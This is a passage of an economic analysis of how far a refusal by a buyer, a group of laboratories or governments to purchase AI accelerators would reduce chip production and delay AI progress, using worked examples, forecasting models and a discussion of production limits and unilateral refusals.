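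The effect of a refusal to buy AI chips would have been hard to isolate in October 2026. In the weeks before the memory makers reported their results, Oracle invoked a contract clause to protect itself against delays at a data centre in New Mexico, CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose, and Microsoft withdrew from a British data-centre project run by the startup Nscale. A supplier that cut its plans that month could have been responding to any of these events. New products also complicate comparisons over time, because the number of chips from each wafer changes between generations of accelerator. Nvidia plans to revise its prices in its next financial year to recover higher costs, which could hide a fall in demand if a study tracks only prices.

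Share prices, which economists often use in event studies, would not help much because they respond to expected profits. A supplier that makes the same number of chips but sells them for less earns less profit.

### One cancellation, measured twice

A supplier makes 100 accelerators a quarter and has orders for 130. It plans to add capacity for another 70 a quarter by the beginning of 2030. In January 2027, a customer that was due to receive 20 accelerators a quarter, rising to 34 by 2030, unexpectedly cancels all its future purchases.

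The queue shrinks from 30 to ten, which is still enough to keep the factory full. But the supplier reconsiders its plans and orders machines for only 46 more accelerators a quarter. All the numbers are invented.

| | Expected without the cancellation | Actual | Difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly output after six months | 100 | 101 | +1 | 3 |
| New capacity ordered after one year | 70 | 46 | −24 | 7 |
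| Quarterly output after three years | 170 | 146 | −24 | 8 |

After six months there is no sign of an effect, but allowing for twice the typical error, the output effect could be as high as 0.25. After three years, output is 24 below what was expected, which is three times the typical error. Dividing 24 by 34 gives an output effect of about 0.7, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 1.2. The fall is clear only because the example assumes outsiders could predict the supplier's output three years ahead to within about 5%, far better than anyone has managed for TSMC.

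Finding no fall in output in the first year would not show which case holds, because both full displacement and a delayed fall predict it. Output after six months depends on how many other customers were waiting, while output after three years depends on what the supplier decided to build. If the fall is delayed, a researcher who stopped after six months would report full displacement, and one who looked only at 2030 would find a fall but could not tell whether it began immediately.

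Suppliers' orders for manufacturing machines can distinguish a delayed fall from full displacement long before new plants open. If accelerator output, measured in total computing power, falls below expectations within a year by more than forecasting errors can explain, displacement is partial. If output holds up but suppliers order fewer machines in total or postpone plants, a delayed fall is likely. If output holds up and suppliers don't change their orders or building plans for a year, full displacement is the better explanation. Either of these last two conclusions could still be wrong until the plants open, because a supplier can reinstate a cancelled machine order when new customers arrive, or stop building a plant it had decided to keep.

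Even a perfect study would apply only to markets like the one where the buyer cancelled. If the queue had been shorter, the cancellation in the example could have reduced output within six months.

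## How much would a refusal slow AI development?

A fall in chip production slows AI development only if companies would have used the missing chips to build better models. AI laboratories use computing power to train models for release, to run experiments on how to train them, and to run finished models for customers and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%.

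Running models for customers doesn't improve the models directly, but the revenue pays for more chips. Running models is also becoming harder to separate from research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Experiments help researchers make software more efficient. If they learn to train the same model with a third of the computing, every chip they own can do three times as much training. Forecasters multiply the computing used for training by software efficiency to get "effective compute", a method that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces through several earlier forecasts. A cut in chip production reduces the computing available for training. It also leaves less computing for experiments, so software improves more slowly.

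### New chips join an existing stock

Each year's production adds to the chips already running. If the stock triples every year, two-thirds of the chips running in December are less than a year old. Suppose the world starts with one unit of computing and, without a refusal, would have 3, 9 and 27 units at the end of the next three years. The table shows how far the stock falls short of those amounts if a refusal cuts production by 6.9%, ignoring chips that wear out.

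| End of year | Refusal lasts one year | Refusal continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –4.6% | –4.6% |
| 2 | –1.5% | –6.1% |
| 3 | –0.5% | –6.6% |

A refusal that lasts one year has almost no effect two years later, because later production is so much larger. If the stock grew only 1.7-fold a year, the first-year shortfall would be smaller, at 2.8%, but would fade more slowly.

Some people think the chips already running would be enough for extremely capable AI, given better software. If they are right, new chips affect only how soon researchers find that software.

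### What happens if computing stops growing

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In a 2026 online discussion of a proposed ban on new data centres, a developer of the group's forecasting model used it to estimate what would happen if computing for experiments and training stopped growing.

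| Growth in computing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Ends at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Ends at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, and stopping in 2029 delays it by about one. By 2029 the laboratories would already have, and would keep, most of the computing power they needed to reach the milestone.

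The developer also explained the 2027 result with a simpler calculation, assuming that ten times as much computing for experiments produces 2.5 times as much research effort. That computing is growing two- to threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 each year. Growth in research staff multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2, so computing accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

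If computing stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate. Software progress slows gradually, because the missing experiments take time to matter, and averages about half its normal rate over the first 12 years. The computing used for training also stops growing. If growth in training computing and software progress had each supplied half of AI progress, AI would advance at about a quarter of its former speed over those 12 years.

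The 2.5 figure comes from interviews and surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has tested it by reducing a laboratory's supply of chips. The simpler calculation also ignores AI systems that do research themselves. The starting date may also be too late. In a spring 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the milestone is that close, stopping growth in 2027 would delay it by less than nine years, for the same reason that stopping in 2029 causes little delay in the table.

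No single buyer could cause anything close to three years without growth in computing. If computing would otherwise triple each year, such a pause would leave laboratories with 96% less than they would have had. A refusal that cut chip production by a few per cent would leave computing growing almost as fast as before, so taking a few per cent of the nine years would be the wrong way to estimate the delay.

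Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a milder slowdown. They measure AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 both the time horizon and the computing used for research grew at steady rates. In their model, software improves only through experiments, and this leads to a simple relationship:

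growth in time horizon = a constant × growth in research computing

The time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. The constant of proportionality depends on how strongly the time horizon responds to training computing and how much experiments improve software.

To test part of this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same training methods, so differences in ability should come mostly from computing. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training data. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

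They then applied the relationship to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach 80% seven years later than that trend suggests. AI has improved so quickly since then that these dates may already be too late, but they show that a lasting fall in the growth rate matters far more than a small one-off loss of chips.

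Some of that slowdown may happen without any refusal. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each larger expansion of computing capacity takes longer to build, and that companies can expand tenfold at a time and decide after each expansion whether to continue.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Losing chips does little harm to research if researchers can replace them with more careful thinking. Economists would then call chips and thinking substitutes. If every good idea instead needs a large experiment, the two are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, and research slows almost as much as computing does.

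In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues account for researchers as well as chips, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI that weights labour at about two-thirds and computing at one-third. Ten times the computing would then produce about 2.1 times the research effort, a little less than the 2.5 in the AI Futures calculation. Halving the growth of computing would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because staff numbers would keep rising.

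Cunningham and colleagues suggest a different way to estimate the weights. A company that spends efficiently on research will buy each input until an extra dollar is equally useful on any of them. Under standard assumptions, an input's weight, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%, then equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If most of the rest went to computing, its weight is about two-thirds, roughly the reverse of the OpenAI estimate.

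A 6.9% fall in computing reduces research effort by about 2.3% if computing has a weight of one-third, and by 4.7% if it has a weight of two-thirds. Under the AI Futures assumption, the reduction is 2.8%.

Both sets of weights describe inputs that can partly replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2025 attempt to measure directly how far they can do so, using changes in the relative cost of labour and computing, was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare the results, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

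AI agents do the work of researchers but run on accelerators, so a laboratory that replaces people with agents may become more dependent on chips. But AI might also improve its own software so effectively that progress speeds up without extra chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities. They think the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been increasing. If it reached 15%, a refusal to buy new chips would do much less to slow AI development. The relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found would also no longer hold, because their model excludes this possibility.

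### A buyer with a tenth of the market

Suppose a laboratory that buys 10% of the world's accelerators stops buying them permanently. Under the earlier formula, production falls by 1.8% if supply responds weakly to price (an output effect of 0.18) and by 6.9% if it responds strongly (an output effect of 0.69). After a few years, the total stock of computing falls by nearly as much.

| | Output effect 0.18 | Output effect 0.69 |
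|---|---|---|
| Fall in total computing | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Fall in research effort | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Delay if computing triples each year | 6 days | 24 days |
| Delay if it grows 1.7-fold each year | 12 days | 49 days |

The fall in research effort is calculated by assuming that ten times the computing gives 2.5 times the effort. Each delay is how much later the world reaches a given amount of computing. When computing triples every year, a 6.9% shortfall takes only 24 days to make up.

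Slower research adds little to these delays. In the AI Futures calculation, research effort grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a 2.8% shortfall would put it about 22 days behind. The computing and research delays happen at the same time, so AI progress as a whole would be about three weeks late rather than six.

Even if no other buyer took the refused chips, losing 10% of production would delay AI development by only 35 days at threefold annual growth, or about ten weeks at 1.7-fold growth. The delay depends less on how many of those chips go to other buyers than on how small one buyer's purchases are compared with a year's growth.

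These figures are based on the assumption that all computing is equally useful for AI progress, whoever owns it. That assumption is poor if a few leading laboratories make most of the advances. With an output effect of 0.18, the other buyers' purchases rise by 9%, which puts them about 29 days ahead of where they would have been. With an output effect of 0.69, they gain about 11 days.

A refusal could therefore speed up the most advanced AI while reducing the total number of chips. Suppose the refusing laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival gets its proportional share of the released chips. With an output effect of 0.18, the rival reaches the leader's next milestone about two months after the leader would have. If the refusing laboratory is behind its rival, the milestone comes about a month earlier than it would have without the refusal. If a cloud company that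 mostly rents chips to retailers and banks bought the released chips instead, the refusal might speed up the most advanced AI less.

The refusing laboratory's own research would slow down much more than AI development overall. It would keep its existing chips, but a competitor that started with the same number and tripled its stock each year would have nine times as many after two years. One estimate based on the AI Futures model is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Rivals would lose something too, because laboratories learn from each other's published research, former staff and products.

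Scarcity may also make researchers use computing more carefully. Laboratories now often run large experiments because that is faster than thinking of smaller ones. The software improvements that made OpenAI's model 20% cheaper to serve saved more than the 6.9% in the example, at least for that model. But OpenAI would probably have made most of them anyway, and only the extra savings a shortage prompts would offset a refusal.

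Some software improvements also need scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of early-stage training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. If this is right, laboratories with fewer chips would miss some of the software gains as well.

### From one customer to governments

The next table applies the same method to larger and smaller buyers. Each range runs from a supply elasticity of 0.2 (weak response) to 2 (strong response), with a demand elasticity of one.

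| Who refuses | Share of purchases | Fall in production | Delay at threefold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single company | 0.1% | 0.02–0.07% | 1–5 hours | 3–11 hours |
| One leading laboratory | 10% | 2–7% | 6–24 days | 2–7 weeks |
| All leading laboratories | 50% | 11–37% | 1–5 months | 3–10 months |
| Governments | 75% | 21–60% | 2.5–10 months | 5–21 months |

The shares are illustrative, although 75% is roughly the United States' share of AI computing. If either of the two smallest buyers refused, production could fall by close to zero in the first year or two, because other customers are waiting to buy the chips.

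A refusal by all the leading laboratories would slow development more than the table suggests, because no close rival would be left to take over their research. The chips would go to companies that are worse at building advanced models, and many of those companies would use them to run existing models. The main difficulty is getting every laboratory to join. A laboratory that stayed out could buy chips more cheaply and attract the others' customers, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. They might solve this with a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. But an agreement among competitors to buy less may break competition law, so they would probably need government approval.

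Governments can make a refusal compulsory and stop others from buying the chips. If governments whose countries make 75% of purchases kept the refused chips from everyone else, world purchases would fall by 75%. The delay would be about 15 months at threefold annual growth, or more than two and a half years at 1.7-fold annual growth. Beijing's instructions to Chinese companies in 2026 came closer to this than any laboratory could, since hundreds of thousands of H200s went into storage.

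Each of these groups can refuse only what it has not already agreed to buy or rent, unless it pays to get out of the contract. A laboratory with a five-year rental contract has to keep paying, and a cloud company that has placed a binding order may have to take delivery. A company that has to accept chips it doesn't want could still leave them switched off, as in the earlier warehouse example. Governments could release companies from their contracts by law, though suppliers would probably demand compensation for plants they had built to fill the orders.

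The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China act together, goes much further than a refusal to buy chips. It recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it enough to prepare. A ten-year delay is at least five times as long as any in the table. It would require governments to limit the growth of computing every year, or to restrict what companies do with the chips they already have.

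### Limits on production

Governments could instead limit how many accelerators manufacturers make. In the example of a factory that makes 100 accelerators and sells them at $30,000 each, a limit of 90 would mean ten fewer accelerators, no matter who wanted to buy them. If the elasticity of demand is one, the price rises to about $33,300 and the factory's revenue stays at $3 million. Its costs fall, so its profit rises.

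If a buyer refuses ten accelerators and the factory keeps making 100, the price has to fall to $27,000 to sell them all. The factory loses $300,000 of revenue, but it still supplies 100 chips. Manufacturers therefore have more reason to oppose a refusal than a limit, at least in the short run, although a limit would also stop them from growing.

The concentration of manufacturing in a few firms, which causes the shortage, would also make a limit easier to enforce, because TSMC, three memory companies and ASML would be almost the only firms to inspect. Limiting high-bandwidth memory would do less damage outside AI than limiting advanced logic. A limit on one company would work less well, because its competitors could buy the machines it no longer needed.

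A small limit would also achieve little. If computing triples each year, manufacturers add two units for every unit already running. Halving the growth rate, so that computing takes two years to triple, would mean adding only 0.73 units in the first year, a 63% cut in production. Under the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found, AI progress would run at half its pace for as long as growth stayed that low. The 95% cut in *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* would leave computing growing by about 10% a year, close to the AI Futures case in which growth ends.

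Once a limit on chip production is in place, refusing to buy chips no longer reduces production unless demand falls below the limit. Manufacturers make the permitted number of chips and sell them to someone else.

Limits on data centres restrict chips less directly. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new ones in the United States. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts the political case for a moratorium but argues that it is bad policy. Existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could replace old chips with better ones. Companies could also build abroad. They would order fewer chips only if they couldn't find enough space elsewhere.

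### Should a laboratory refuse alone?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for such a policy is that if a cautious laboratory stops alone, less cautious ones will build the most dangerous systems. The cautious laboratory would also lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to slow down later, when the risks are greater and a few extra months might be worth more.

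The chip calculations partly support this argument. In the 10% example, Anthropic's competitors would gain about a month if supply is inflexible. But the argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals when it mattered, and evidence about the chip market cannot establish that.

Critics reply that a safety-minded laboratory speeds up the race by taking part in it. There is evidence for this in the chip market too, since cloud companies and manufacturers plan around the demand they expect from OpenAI and Anthropic. If rivals also buy chips partly to keep up with Anthropic, the output effect understates what Anthropic's purchases add.

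Some critics also doubt that another developer will always do the work that one refuses to do. Many academics were sceptical of large language models before OpenAI spent heavily on them, and without that spending the field might have taken years longer to try them. This argument is good for 2019 or 2020 but weaker for 2026, when several companies already know the approach works and don't have enough chips to pursue it.

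A laboratory can also slow its research while keeping its chips. If it stops training new models, as OpenAI did for some of its models during 2026, it can use the chips to serve customers or leave them idle. Its rivals then get no extra hardware, though the revenue from customers may pay for more research later.

Other people value a refusal mainly as a signal. When a laboratory warns about AI while building it, people may ask why it doesn't stop. If it gave up billions of dollars of revenue, politicians and researchers might take the warning more seriously, as many did when the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak publicly about the dangers.

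Even a small political effect could outweigh the direct one. Suppose a refusal by one laboratory raised the chance of an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* by one percentage point. If that agreement delayed superintelligence by ten years, the expected delay would be about 37 days, compared with 6 to 24 days from forgoing the chips, at threefold growth. The one-percentage-point figure is invented. The true effect might be negative, because a laboratory that stopped might lose its influence over regulation, or governments might conclude that its business had failed.

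If a buyer said it was refusing chips because AI was too dangerous, politicians would have more reason to act than if it said AI was earning too little, but TSMC would have less reason to cut its plans.

A laboratory that wants others to join a refusal could promise to sign no new chip contracts if named competitors did the same, and keep buying until they agreed. This would protect its position while it waited, but it would be a much weaker signal than stopping alone, because the laboratory would give up nothing unless the others accepted.
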